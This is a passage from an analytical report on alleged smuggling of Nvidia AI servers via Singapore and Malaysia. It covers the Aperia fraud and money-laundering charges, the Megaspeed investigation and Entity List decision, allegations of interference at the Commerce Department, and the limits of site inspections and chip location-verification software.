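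According to Singapore Statutes Online's *Penal Code 1871 s 424B*, a person can be guilty whether or not the false representation was important ("material") to the matter at hand. The maximum penalty is 20 years in prison, a fine or both. The section came into force on 28 July 2023, less than four months before the first of the alleged statements.

Singapore's older offence of cheating is harder to prove in a case like this one. Prosecutors must show that the deception led the victim to do something that caused harm or was likely to, according to the law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Amendments to Penal Code introduced by Criminal Law Reform Act* (2020). Dell and Supermicro sold their servers and presumably received the money, so it might be difficult to show that they lost anything. The newer offence depends on what the accused did and intended, and does not require an identifiable victim.

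Prosecutors also do not have to show where the servers ended up. If an Aperia executive told Dell that Aperia would run 100 servers itself, but had already agreed to sell them, the statement would be false whether the buyer kept the servers in Singapore or sent them to Johor or Shenzhen. Prosecutors could prove the falsehood with the order form sent to Dell and an earlier contract to resell the same machines.

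A conviction would therefore show that a buyer had lied to a supplier about the end user, without proving that anything reached China. Such a lie is often a step in diversion, but a company might also lie to get around a supplier's limits on resale. An acquittal would not show that the servers had stayed out of China, because the court might have found that the accused believed what they told the supplier.

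Some reports have blurred this distinction. *Exec pleads no guilty in Singapore over alleged smuggling of Nvidia chips* (Hess, 2026) presents the case as an allegation that the accused rerouted the servers to China. But the police statements of February 2025, April 2026 and July 2026 do not mention China, Nvidia or US export controls. Tom's Hardware explains more accurately that prosecutors used fraud and money-laundering charges because Singapore law does not cover the US controls.

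### The bungalow and the 917 servers

The money-laundering charges depend on the alleged fraud. Singapore's law on the proceeds of crime forbids acquiring the benefits of criminal conduct or converting them into other property. The alleged crime is the deception of the server suppliers, so if that did not happen, the dividends and bonuses were ordinary income.

The largest charge concerns Wei's purchase of a Good Class Bungalow, a detached house in one of Singapore's most exclusive residential areas, for about S$55 million (US$42 million) in 2024. Prosecutors allege that about S$38 million of this came from the fraud. The police have issued an order that prevents the house's sale and have seized about S$1 million from bank accounts. Headlines about S$56 million in "seized" assets combine the house and the bank funds, although the police have not taken the house.

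Wei faces two other charges of receiving about S$5.8 million in his personal accounts, of which S$3.2 million allegedly came from the fraud. Woon and Lim each allegedly received about S$1.2 million, including around S$1 million in criminal proceeds.

Prosecutors treat only part of each sum as criminal, so to prove these charges in full they would have to prove the fraud and also trace the money from particular server deals to the executives' accounts and the house. This may be why investigators asked for bank statements so early.

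In Shi's case, the alleged proceeds are the servers themselves. Prosecutors allege that Aperia International obtained them by fraud, and that Superphi and NJ Global Financial therefore handled the benefits of a crime when they acquired them. Shi allegedly consented to the purchases and had reasonable grounds to believe the servers had been obtained that way. CNA's *Fifth person charged in Singapore over alleged fraud conspiracy* (2026) makes clear that he allegedly consented to money laundering by the two companies, although AsiaOne at one point calls his alleged offence consenting to fraud.

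According to *Singapore Executive Faces Money Laundering Charges in Nvidia-Linked Case* (Boult, 2026), the purchases took place between May 2024 and February 2025 and were worth more than US$100 million. If the total was close to US$100 million, the 917 servers cost an average of only about US$109,000 each. A server with eight H100s usually costs several hundred thousand dollars, so either the total was far higher or many of the servers had cheaper or fewer chips. It would therefore be a mistake to estimate the number of smuggled H100s by multiplying 917 by eight.

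The sales could strengthen the fraud case against Aperia, because a company that resells a server soon after buying it is hard to describe as its end user. Prosecutors would still have to match the 917 servers to particular statements that Aperia made to its suppliers, and the police have not published such a match. The sales are also not evidence of export, because a buyer could keep the servers in Singapore.

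### What the minister knew about the destination

K. Shanmugam, the minister for home affairs and law, held a press conference on 3 March 2025, five days after the raids. According to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Transcript of Media Conference With Mr K Shanmugam* (2025), he said that the tip had not come from any country and that the United States had made no request about the case. He also rejected speculation linking the case to possible evasion of US export controls, saying, "This case is unrelated."

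That sentence is puzzling, because he went on to say that the servers might contain Nvidia chips and other items subject to those controls. He probably meant that Singapore had started the investigation on its own and was enforcing its own laws. He called the information preliminary. "We assessed that the servers may contain Nvidia chips," he said, adding that this was the most he could say. Later newspaper reports, including Devaraj's, made the claim stronger, saying that the servers "most likely" contained items under US controls.

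The servers had gone from Singapore to Malaysia, but Shanmugam did not know for certain whether Malaysia was their final destination. He said there was some basis for assuming they had gone further, but he did not want to speculate. When a Bloomberg reporter asked whether any of the chips had reached China, and DeepSeek in particular, he said he would be happy to share that information at an appropriate time if Singapore had it.

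He also said investigators suspected that someone had given Singapore's agencies inaccurate customs declarations about where the servers were going. The charges the police have described do not include this possible offence. It would be harder to prove than the lie about the end user alleged in the fraud charges, because prosecutors would need to know the servers' intended destination.

The reported link to DeepSeek came from the Singapore broadcaster CNA. *Singapore charges three for fraud reportedly linked to Nvidia chips*, in The Guardian Nigeria, quotes CNA as saying it "understands" that the cases were linked to the alleged movement of Nvidia chips from Singapore for use by DeepSeek. CNA did not disclose how it knew this, as Lim (2025) noted in Fortune's *Singapore charges three with fraud in cases reportedly linked to smuggling*.

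International news agencies then repeated the link and attributed it to Singapore's media, as in the Reuters report that The Star ran as *Three charged with fraud that media linked to Nvidia chips* (2025). These reports were careful but added no evidence. When several newspapers carried the claim, they were probably all repeating one unsourced sentence from CNA.

Neither the minister nor the police have confirmed the link to DeepSeek that CNA reported, but CNA might still have been right. Its sources could have been investigators who knew more than the minister was willing to say, and a case that begins with an anonymous tip in Singapore can turn out to involve DeepSeek.

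The timing has also encouraged people to connect the two matters, because US officials were already looking into DeepSeek's chips when Singapore's police carried out the raids. Tan (2026) wrote in the November 2026 Straits Times article *Man handed 41 charges in relation to Nvidia chips case* that the case "came to light after" the US investigation. The order of events is correct, but the wording could give the impression that one investigation led to the other, which Shanmugam had denied. News coverage of DeepSeek might have prompted the anonymous tip, but there is no public evidence for that.

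### Servers in Shanghai

In November 2026, Bloomberg reported more specific evidence of a link to China, although it did not involve DeepSeek. Dell servers bought by Aperia Cloud Services had later appeared in Chinese government filings by Shanghai Longteng Intelligent Computing, according to the report. The company's founder, Alice Huang, is a former Megaspeed executive whom Singapore has also investigated. Bloomberg cited the filings and a person familiar with Aperia's purchase, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese Filings Link Nvidia Partner’s Dell Servers to Shanghai AI Firm* (2026).

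These 22 servers contained H800s, according to *Китайскую любовницу Дженсена Хуанга связали с контрабандой чипов NVIDIA в КНР* (2026), a summary of the Bloomberg article by the Russian trade publication ServerNews. Longteng's subsidiary had pledged them, along with 171 servers from other manufacturers, as collateral for two loans. A lender has good reason to check that its collateral exists, so a loan filing is better evidence of where servers are than an export declaration made before they are shipped.

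The choice of chip also suggests that the servers were not meant for use in Singapore. A company planning to use them there could buy H100s without a US licence, so it had little reason to choose the H800, which has slower links between chips. Price or availability might still explain the choice.

However, Bloomberg could not establish how Longteng had obtained the servers. Aperia might have sold them to a company that it believed would keep them in Singapore or Malaysia. The date also matters because H800s could legally go to China until October 2023. At eight chips each, the 22 servers would contain 176 H800s, a small number for a case involving hundreds of millions of dollars. Some hardware bought by Aperia apparently reached China, but these servers are not evidence that most of it did.

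Dell told Bloomberg that it had stopped all sales and support to Aperia in February 2025 because of concerns about diversion. Prosecutors say the Aperia executives had by then been making false statements to suppliers for more than a year.

### Delays and the defence

The court adjourned the three original cases from March to 2 May 2025 and then to 22 August. The prosecution said the police needed more time to review new documents and get responses from people and organisations overseas, according to The Standard. Shanmugam had warned of this problem in March, when he said that Singapore had "no visibility beyond our borders" and had asked the United States and Malaysia for information.

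Of the two requests, the one for American suppliers' records matters more to the case, because those records could show exactly what the buyers had said about the end user, which is the core of the fraud charges. Malaysian records could help establish whether the servers had left Malaysia, but prosecutors do not need to prove that, so a slow reply from Malaysia would do less damage than missing emails from a supplier. Investigators have also sought information relating to Supermicro.

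On 6 July 2026, when prosecutors brought the additional charges against Wei, the court raised his bail to S$1.25 million, CNA's *Tech firm CEO charged with laundering S$38 million in bungalow purchase* (2026) reports. The court also scheduled pre-trial conferences, where the judge and lawyers prepare for a trial, for Wei and the three Aperia companies on 14 August.

Wei and the companies are contesting all the charges. Their lawyers said they were cooperating so that the authorities would take "the regulatory flux" into consideration (Alkhatib, 2026, *Nvidia chips case*). The lawyers added that the deals had involved suppliers and customers from the United States and elsewhere, and had to comply with the rules of several jurisdictions. Aperia said it regretted that the companies faced the allegations "despite their best efforts", The Edge Singapore reported. Woon and Lim had not indicated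 how they would plead.

The charges concern alleged statements about whether Aperia would keep the servers or sell them, not whether it needed US licences. Aperia did not need to understand US export law to know what it planned to do with a server. A company trading across several countries might well have been unsure whether it needed a US licence for a particular customer, because the rules were changing. The tighter US limits of October 2023 took effect in November, the month of the first alleged statements, and the AI Diffusion Rule followed in January 2025.

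The defence might do better by disputing what "end user" means. A cloud company can own a server, keep it in its racks and rent it to a customer who decides what to run on it. An executive could honestly call the company the end user, even if a supplier meant the customer. This would be a reasonable defence for servers that Aperia rented out, but it would not explain statements about servers that Aperia already planned to resell. The defence could also argue that Aperia had intended to use the servers and changed its plans after buying them. The dates of any resale contracts would then be crucial, including those for the 917 servers that Aperia International allegedly supplied to Superphi and NJ Global Financial.

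## The Megaspeed investigation and the limits of site inspections

Singapore's police and customs officers began investigating Megaspeed International in February 2025, the same month prosecutors first charged Aperia Group executives. Megaspeed is registered in Singapore and rents out computing power from Nvidia chips in Malaysia and Indonesia, largely to Chinese customers. It became Nvidia's biggest buyer in Southeast Asia within three years of its founding. US officials suspect that it sent some of its chips on to China, which Megaspeed denies. By early December 2026, neither Singapore nor the United States had announced any charges against the company.

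US officials and Nvidia employees have visited Megaspeed's sites, and Nvidia says it has found nothing wrong. But nobody has published an account of where all the chips are.

### How Megaspeed bought its chips

Megaspeed began as part of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud-computing company whose owners include the Chinese central government and several local governments. According to The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* (2025), 7Road split off its Singapore operation in 2023 and renamed it Megaspeed. The split made a large legal difference because the November 2023 US licence requirement applied to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies but not to independent Singapore companies.

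Nvidia's compliance team concluded that Megaspeed was independent, with an owner based outside China and "no China shareholders". Reporters looking into the ownership found a shell company belonging to Megaspeed's Singaporean director, who was based in Shanghai. The shell company's address was that of an accounting firm whose employees did not know how to reach him. A human resources manager at Megaspeed's Singapore office said that most of the directors lived in China and most of the clients were Chinese.

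This evidence matters because the US licence requirement covers companies with their headquarters in China as well as those with a Chinese parent, though it doesn't prove that Megaspeed was a Chinese company. A list of shareholders can help establish only whether a company has a Chinese parent. If the directors ran Megaspeed from Shanghai, BIS could argue that its headquarters were there and that it had needed a licence for every advanced chip it bought after November 2023. Buying them without a licence would be a violation even if all of the chips were still in Malaysia, and no inspection of a data centre could confirm it or rule it out.

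Most of the purchases that reporters traced went through Speedmatrix, a subsidiary that Megaspeed set up in Malaysia in early 2024. The New York Times used shipment records from the trade-data company ImportGenius, which list the importer, the exporter and often the product. Between June 2024 and June 2025, Speedmatrix received more than 200 shipments of restricted Nvidia hardware, worth nearly $2 billion. About half of the hardware arrived in the first three months.

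The main seller was Aivres, a California company. The business-records firm WireScreen identifies it as a subsidiary of Inspur, a Chinese server maker that the US put on the Entity List in 2023 for supporting the Chinese military. Legal experts told The New York Times that Aivres could still buy Nvidia chips freely because it is based in the United States and records its sales as an American company. Neither Aivres nor Inspur responded to the newspaper's questions.

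These records contain details that national totals omit. In a shipment dated 27 June 2024, Aivres sent Speedmatrix $25.4 million of servers by air from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur. The product description mentions H800s, which the US had barred from export to China eight months earlier. The tariff code begins with 8471.80, but Nvidia classifies complete servers under 8471.50, so a search limited to Nvidia's code would have missed the shipment.

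Like Aperia's, these H800s are odd because a company in Malaysia could have bought the faster H100 without a licence. A buyer planning to supply China might have wanted H800s because Chinese companies already used them. But the October 2023 rule must have left sellers with H800s that they could no longer send to China, and a discount on these chips would explain the purchase just as well.

It is unclear where Megaspeed got the money. Some may have come from Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology group Alibaba. In *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks*, Liang (2026) reports from corporate records that under an agreement dated 18 June 2024, nine days before the H800 shipment, Speedmatrix pledged computer and network equipment to Apex as security for contractual obligations. A customer that pays in advance for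 computing power might reasonably ask for such a pledge, and renting computing power to Chinese companies was generally legal then. The pledge is evidence of a close commercial relationship, but it does not show that anything left Malaysia.

Reporters found little to reassure them at the company's premises. The address for Speedmatrix on the shipping records was a run-down shopfront near Kuala Lumpur with a construction company's sign outside. Its actual office was in a shopping mall in Johor, behind reflective glass and fingerprint scanners, and an administrator there told a reporter that it was "not clear" what the company did. Two employees were present at the Singapore premises. A company that rents space in other companies' data centres needs few office staff, though so small a staff would be alarming at one that claimed to build servers.

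### Imported chips and visible chips

In December 2025 Bloomberg published a much larger estimate of the purchases. Cryptopolitan's *Megaspeed’s Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns* (2025) summarises the report, which estimated that Megaspeed imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, containing 136,000 GPUs, from 2023 to November 2025. More than half of the hardware was from the Blackwell generation.

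The comparison behind the suspicion had three steps.

1. Reporters added up the Nvidia hardware in Malaysian and Indonesian customs records for Megaspeed, which a company called Big Trade Data had compiled.
2. They obtained details of what Nvidia's employees had seen on visits to Megaspeed's data centres. Nvidia had shared this inventory with US officials, and it included only a few thousand Blackwell chips.
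3. They subtracted the second number from the first, leaving tens of thousands of chips that Nvidia had not seen in the data centres.

The gap is large whether "more than half" refers to the number of chips or their value, but its size differs. If it refers to the number, Megaspeed imported at least 68,000 Blackwells. If it refers to value, the Blackwells cost at least $2.3 billion, which would buy about 33,000 at $70,000 each.

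Errors in import records could inflate the count of Megaspeed's Blackwell chips. A server that Megaspeed imported into Malaysia and later moved to Indonesia might appear in both countries' records. Vague product descriptions can also make it hard to count the chips in a shipment. But these errors would have to be very large to turn a few thousand Blackwells into more than 30,000.

Storage is a much better explanation for the missing chips. Nvidia told Bloomberg that it also inspected separate warehouses and confirmed that the hardware there had not gone to China. But it declined to say whether the chips in storage added up to the number missing from the data centres. A count of the stored chips could have largely resolved the matter, at least for the day of the visit.

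Megaspeed may have had so much in storage because it bought more than it could install. It completed most of its Nvidia purchases in the six weeks before 15 May 2025, the compliance deadline for the AI Diffusion Rule. If each server used as much power as an H100 server, 17,000 eight-chip servers, enough for 136,000 chips, would need about 220 megawatts, nearly a sixth of Malaysia's data-centre capacity. Blackwell servers need more. But most of the Blackwells had arrived more than six months before Bloomberg's report, a long time to leave billions of dollars of hardware in storage when newer chips were on the way.

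If most of the $4.6 billion arrived around April 2025, Megaspeed alone could account for a large part of Malaysia's record GPU imports that month, although some of its hardware came from the United States or went to Indonesia. But The New York Times traced only about $1 billion of shipments to Speedmatrix in the nine months that included the rush. Either the rest went to other subsidiaries, or the two sets of records differ in some other way.

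Bloomberg also found that a presentation Megaspeed circulated to investors in 2024 described, in Mandarin, a large Nvidia computing cluster in "a specific area" that it did not name. A Chinese company with the same branding as Megaspeed had advertised jobs working on restricted Nvidia GPUs near a site in Shanghai. This might indicate that the chips were in Shanghai, but engineers can manage servers over the internet, so a company with chips in Johor and customers in China could also have a reason to hire in Shanghai.

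Megaspeed rejected the allegations and told Bloomberg that it followed all applicable regulations. In November 2026 it hired outside lawyers for an internal investigation and said that "verifiable evidence" did not support the reports about its business, according to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026).

### The American and Singaporean accounts

In November 2026 Singapore and the United States published separate accounts of their investigations. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs released *Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) on 12 November. The US Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) issued a joint statement dated 16 November, though some reports date it to the next day. Much of the Singaporean account concerns Alice Huang, a Hong Kong resident who was then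 Megaspeed's chief executive and, according to the ministry, one of its key controllers.

| Period | US departments' account | Singapore ministry's account |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Commerce opens an investigation after detecting suspicious activity | – |
| February 2025 | – | Police and customs open an investigation of their own |
| May 2025 | Commerce asks Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed | – |
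| June 2025 | Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its "no sell" list; US agents carry out an end-use check with Singaporean officers and interview Huang | US agents carry out a voluntary check on 24 June; police interview Huang and impound her passport |
| July 2025 onwards | Justice takes the lead in a criminal investigation, at an unstated date after the check | Singapore repeatedly asks for help with Supermicro and gets little |
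| February 2026 | – | Police find insufficient evidence against Huang, who leaves the country |
| November 2026 | The criminal investigation continues | The investigation of Megaspeed and six other people continues |

The US departments and the ministry both report the June 2025 check, but the departments call it an "enforcement action", while the ministry calls it voluntary, meaning that Megaspeed agreed to it. Neither government has published what the inspectors found.

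They also do not give an address. The check probably took place in Singapore, where Megaspeed had an office, because Singaporean police took part and interviewed Huang the same day. If so, the agents could examine documents and question the chief executive but could not have seen most of the chips, because Megaspeed's known data centres were in Malaysia and Indonesia.

The accounts conflict more seriously over when Singapore learned of the American suspicions. The ministry says it first learned of US interest in Megaspeed or Huang from the June check. But three people familiar with an earlier inspection told The New York Times that a BIS official had visited Megaspeed's data centre in Malaysia in September 2024, and that the US had then raised its concerns with Singapore, Malaysia and Nvidia. The joint statement does not mention this visit. Washington might have given Singapore a general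 warning without naming the company, or told an agency that did not pass it on, but the public accounts do not establish whether either happened.

The same discrepancy affects Nvidia, because if officials warned it in the autumn of 2024, its partners kept supplying Megaspeed for more than six months afterward, including during the rush of April and May 2025. Nvidia officials told the newspaper that Megaspeed had raised no red flags.

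Nvidia's public statements also did not mention that, according to the US departments, it had put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. In October 2025, four months after the listing, Nvidia's spokesman said employees had visited Megaspeed that week, "found no evidence of diversion" and confirmed that it was "running a small commercial cloud", as US rules allowed. Nvidia confirmed that Megaspeed had not placed new orders for months, but did not explain why.

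These positions are compatible, because a supplier can stop selling to a customer under investigation without finding any wrongdoing. But the listing suggests that Nvidia was less comfortable with Megaspeed than its statement implied. "Small" is also a strange description of Nvidia's largest customer in the region, even if $2 billion was less than 2 per cent of Nvidia's yearly data-centre sales. Bloomberg reported that another batch of Blackwells reached Megaspeed in November 2025, after the listing. A server maker or reseller might have supplied them from existing stock.

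### Why Singapore did not charge Alice Huang

The companies under investigation had bought servers and sent them through Singapore to Malaysia. The Singapore police wanted to know whether the servers had then gone somewhere else, contrary to declarations made in Singapore. To prove such an offence, prosecutors need evidence of where the servers went after leaving Singapore. The Aperia case is different because prosecutors can instead try to prove that executives lied to Dell about who would use the machines.

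In February 2026 the police, after consulting the Attorney-General's Chambers, concluded that there was not enough evidence that Huang had committed an offence related to the declarations. But they found that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role at Megaspeed. She received a stern warning, which is not a conviction, and the authorities barred her from returning. The police gave back her passport on 26 February and she left that day.

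"Insufficient evidence" could mean that Huang had nothing to do with any false declaration, or that the evidence was in countries where the Singapore police could not collect it. The ministry's decision did not concern US law, so American prosecutors could reach a different conclusion from the same facts.

The later report about servers in Shanghai does not resolve this. A subsidiary of a company Huang founded pledged 22 H800 servers as collateral there, but Aperia, not Megaspeed, had bought them. The report appeared nine months after the Singapore police made their decision about her.

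Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs blamed part of the difficulty on Supermicro, which it said had provided "limited cooperation". Singapore's police and prosecutors raised this with US authorities at a meeting on 7 July 2025 and asked for help. Starting that September, the police repeated the request to the Justice Department and the FBI several times. More than a year later, the ministry said it had still received little information about the company.

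It did not explain what Supermicro had sold, or to whom. Supermicro probably would not have records of where a buyer sent the servers after delivery, so even its full cooperation might not have been enough to prove a false declaration.

The US departments did not respond to the complaint in their joint statement. They may have had a legitimate reason to hold back, since prosecutors often avoid sharing evidence that might expose their own criminal investigations. Bloomberg's *US Said to Suspect Nvidia Chips Smuggled to Alibaba Via Thailand* (2026) reports that the Justice Department was investigating Megaspeed and, in 2026, outlined an alleged smuggling scheme involving Supermicro's co-founder. Singapore made its decision about Huang without records that it considered relevant.

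None of the six other people under investigation has been in Singapore since the investigation began, so the police cannot take their passports, as they did Huang's, to make sure they are available for questioning.

### The Entity List decision

On 23 November 2026, BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List, with immediate effect. According to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026), it did so a few hours after Nvidia's board brought back Jensen Huang, who had resigned as chief executive less than two weeks earlier after admitting to a relationship with Alice Huang (no relation).

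Three of the seven companies are in Singapore: Megaspeed, its parent Swiftdata, and Apex. BIS lists another three, Speedmatrix, MSFusion and PT Megaspeed International, under Malaysia. The seventh is Megaspeed's Thai subsidiary. "PT" is the usual prefix for an Indonesian company, so PT Megaspeed International may be connected to Megaspeed's business in Indonesia.

Anyone supplying these companies with goods subject to US export rules, not only AI chips, now needs a licence, and BIS will review applications with a presumption of denial. The requirement also covers re-exports and transfers within a country, so a Malaysian reseller needs a licence to sell US-regulated servers to Speedmatrix. IANS's *US curbs exports to Megaspeed, Alibaba unit* (2026) points out that the decision is neither a criminal conviction nor a ban on all business with the companies.

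The End-User Review Committee makes the decision. It includes officials from the departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, and sometimes the Treasury. No judge takes part, and the committee does not have to hear the company first. It can add a company by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one.

The legal standard is much lower than in a criminal trial, which requires proof beyond reasonable doubt that somebody broke the law. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Further Restricts China’s Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Computing Capabilities* says there must be "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that the company has been involved, is involved, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests.

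For Megaspeed, BIS relied on a "significant risk" that the companies were, or would become, involved in diverting advanced computing hardware to unauthorised users or uses. Bot Mutiny notes that the rule does not state that a diversion occurred or identify any chips that reached an unauthorised user.

Suppose BIS knew only that a company had imported 50,000 chips, could show inspectors 5,000 of them, had hidden its ownership and had close links to Chinese buyers. On that evidence, the committee could reasonably conclude that there was a significant risk of diversion, even if the other 45,000 chips later turned up in a warehouse, but a jury should acquit the company of smuggling.

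According to Liang, BIS also stated that the US government had determined the companies "to be acting contrary" to American interests. This is standard wording for Entity List decisions and does not specify what any of the companies did. BIS may have had stronger evidence and withheld it while the criminal investigation continued, but the published text alone is not evidence that chips reached China.

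Alibaba called the listing of its subsidiary "erroneous" because Apex had "never diverted advanced computing chips subject to US export restrictions", and said it would seek all legal avenues to protect its rights. This denial does not fully answer the decision, because Apex could have a perfect record and still meet the legal standard if officials had specific grounds to think it posed a risk. Alibaba would probably need to show that those grounds were wrong or too weak. Officials could have connected the two companies because of the public record of the pledge from Speedmatrix, but BIS did not say whether it had relied on that record.

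The listing came more than two years after the US investigation began and 17 months after Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. It can make future purchases and transfers harder, but it does not help locate the 136,000 chips the company had reportedly imported by then.

The day after the announcement, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said that his country did not want companies to use it to get around US export controls. He said that Singapore helped with American checks and that its own investigation was still under way.

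### The charge of political interference

The delay added to suspicions that Nvidia or its allies in government had slowed the investigation. Slashdot's *Commerce Dept. Chip Inquiry Was Halted After Nvidia Intervention* (2026) quotes a New York Times report of 9 November 2026 that work at the Commerce Department had come to a "sudden halt" late in 2025.

Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) gives the sequence of events, based mainly on accounts from unnamed officials. In August 2025 Nvidia's general counsel told the investigators by email that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who oversees BIS, had given the company permission to contact them about the case. The investigators declined to meet and forwarded the emails. Within hours, Kessler told them to handle the case "strictly by the book". Later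 that year the Commerce Department paused its work at the Justice Department's request, and the case moved there.

The Commerce Department said it had been "aggressively enforcing its rules" and had followed proper procedure. In the joint statement, the two departments credited the investigation to the "excellent work" of the Commerce Department under its secretary, Howard Lutnick. They did not discuss the emails or say when Commerce had stopped its own work.

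On this evidence, Nvidia tried to talk to the investigators and a senior official was apparently willing to let it, which is improper if the aim was to influence the outcome. But companies under scrutiny often contact the agencies involved, and the staff refused the meeting. The pause came after the emails, but that does not establish that the emails caused it. Agencies commonly stop a civil or administrative inquiry when prosecutors open a criminal one, because the two investigations can interfere with each other. The date and text of the Justice Department's request would help show whether this was why the inquiry was paused.

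A broader allegation followed on 3 December, when CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (2026) cited insiders who accused Lutnick and his deputies of obstructing investigations of Nvidia chip exports. According to the extracts in Political Wire's *Lutnick and Aides Impeded Probes Into Chip Smuggling* (2026), dozens of investigations nearly stopped in 2025, a former official said cases "died inside Commerce," and frustrated staff began passing cases to the FBI.

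This account and the earlier one could give opposite explanations for the same transfer. The move was probably routine if the Justice Department asked for the Megaspeed case, but it was a sign of obstruction if investigators sent the case to the FBI because they could not make progress. The extracts refer to dozens of cases, and it is unclear from them whether Megaspeed was one. President Trump added to the confusion on 16 November when he said of Lutnick, "He might have delayed it."

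Democrats in Congress are examining whether Nvidia's contacts influenced the investigation, according to Outlook India (2026), and the Republican chairs of three House committees asked Nvidia's chief executive to attend a closed briefing. Lutnick is due to testify about Nvidia on 17 December.

Two years without a charge would count somewhat in Megaspeed's favour if the investigation had been free and thorough, but would show very little if it had been obstructed. Interference, if it happened, would not itself be evidence that the company smuggled anything.

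### What an inspection can establish

In an end-use check, the exporter lists the goods it shipped, ideally with serial numbers, and an official visits the buyer to look for them. If the serial numbers match, the official knows that the chips were there on the day of the visit.

If a site inspection finds a machine's serial number in a Johor data centre on 1 September, it rules out that the machine was in Shenzhen that day, but it does not show where the machine will be on 1 October. Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling* describes alleged schemes in which companies removed the chips from servers after an inspection, much like the "phantom data centres" in the allegations about DeepSeek.

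The official who visited Megaspeed in September 2024 found Nvidia hardware still in its boxes at Sedenak Tech Park, a group of data centres in Johor. The chips were where they should have been, but the boxes worried US officials because a smuggler might show hardware to an inspector and then ship it on without ever installing it. The hardware might also have been boxed for an ordinary reason, such as a delay in connecting the power. The rush to beat the May 2025 deadline cannot explain these boxes, because BIS did not publish the AI Diffusion Rule, which set that deadline, until January 2025.

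A second visit could have shown whether Megaspeed had installed the servers. The officials who described the first visit suspected that some of the chips had gone to China but said they had no conclusive evidence.

The public also cannot tell how complete Nvidia's visits were. In mid-November 2025 the company said its visits had confirmed that Megaspeed's GPUs were "where they are supposed to be". In mid-December it said it had identified "substantially" all of the products and would visit again. Cryptopolitan does not report what share that was. If it was 95 per cent of 136,000 chips, 6,800 would still be unaccounted for, more than three times the 2,048 that DeepSeek said it had used to train V3.

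Inspectors can detect a large diversion without looking at every server. If a company is supposed to have 17,000 servers, for example, inspectors can choose serial numbers at random and ask to see those machines.

| Share of servers missing | Chips missing | Chance that 100 random checks find nothing wrong | Chance with 300 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13,600 | 0.003% | Almost zero |
| 1% | 1,360 | 37% | 5% |
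| 0.1% | 136 | 90% | 74% |

A few hundred checks would therefore very likely expose the loss of more than a thousand chips. But this works only if the inspectors have a complete list, choose the machines themselves and can reach every site on the same day, so that the company cannot choose what to show or move servers between visits. Serial numbers on the outside of a server also do not guarantee that the original chips are still inside it.

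An inspection also cannot show who is using the chips over the internet or where their owner is headquartered. The chips could therefore have been in place, as Nvidia said, even if the US was right to suspect another violation.

The US has few people to make these visits. Policy researchers and journalists widely reported in 2025 that BIS had one export control officer, the official who carries out such checks abroad, to cover Southeast Asia. At one visit per working day, that officer would need more than five months to visit each of Malaysia's 117 approved data-centre projects once, and would have no time for Singapore, Thailand or Indonesia during that time.

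Suppliers can do some of the checking themselves. According to Fortune, The Information reported in December 2024 that Nvidia had asked Supermicro and Dell to audit their Southeast Asian customers and verify that the customers still had their servers. Server makers are well placed to do this because they know the serial numbers. But they also want to keep their customers, and finding that servers had disappeared could raise questions about their own sales.

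### Location software and the Chip Security Act

Software that estimates a chip's location could fill some of the gaps between site inspections. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia had built such software, starting with the Blackwell generation. Customers can choose to install it. The software measures how long messages take to travel between a chip and Nvidia's servers, and uses the chip's security features to confirm that the chip's replies are genuine.

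The method relies on the limited speed of signals in optical fibre, about 200,000 kilometres a second. A message can therefore travel at most 100 kilometres each way per millisecond of round-trip time. If a server in Singapore receives a chip's reply after 5 milliseconds, the chip must be within 500 kilometres. It could be in Johor but not in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds.

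A slow reply does not prove that a chip has left Malaysia, because network congestion can delay a message from Johor by 30 milliseconds. If the reply really comes from the chip in question, a smuggler could delay it but could not make it arrive faster than light allows.

The larger weakness is that installation is voluntary. An honest data centre could use the software to prove that its chips were in place, but a smuggler would not install it.

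Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and a bipartisan group proposed a companion bill in the House the same month. The original bill would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced chips before export. Exporters would also have to tell BIS if they learned that a chip was somewhere other than its declared location, or that someone had tampered with the verification mechanism.

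Nvidia has argued against building compulsory controls into its chips, saying hackers could exploit any "backdoor" or "kill switch". This objection is stronger against a switch that can disable a chip remotely, which would be a valuable target for attackers, than against a mechanism that only responds to location requests. Nvidia also has to consider its sales in China, where the authorities questioned it in July 2025 about possible backdoors in its H20 chip.

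If Megaspeed's chips had carried such a mechanism, Nvidia could have compared the replies with the 136,000 chips in the import records and found out quickly how many were running in Southeast Asia. It would still have needed to send someone to the warehouses, because a chip without power cannot reply.

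## US criminal cases against alleged smugglers

US prosecutors had not charged Megaspeed by early December 2026, but since August 2025 they had announced chip-smuggling charges against sixteen people and one other company. In November 2026, the Departments of Commerce and Justice also counted seventeen defendants, in six investigations under the Trump administration. Five of the six cases involve an alleged route through Southeast Asia.

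The company and at least two of the people have pleaded guilty. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) also mentions court judgments and a decision to exclude key evidence, but does not name the cases. Everything else comes from complaints, which an investigator swears to, and indictments, which a grand jury approves after hearing only the prosecution's side.

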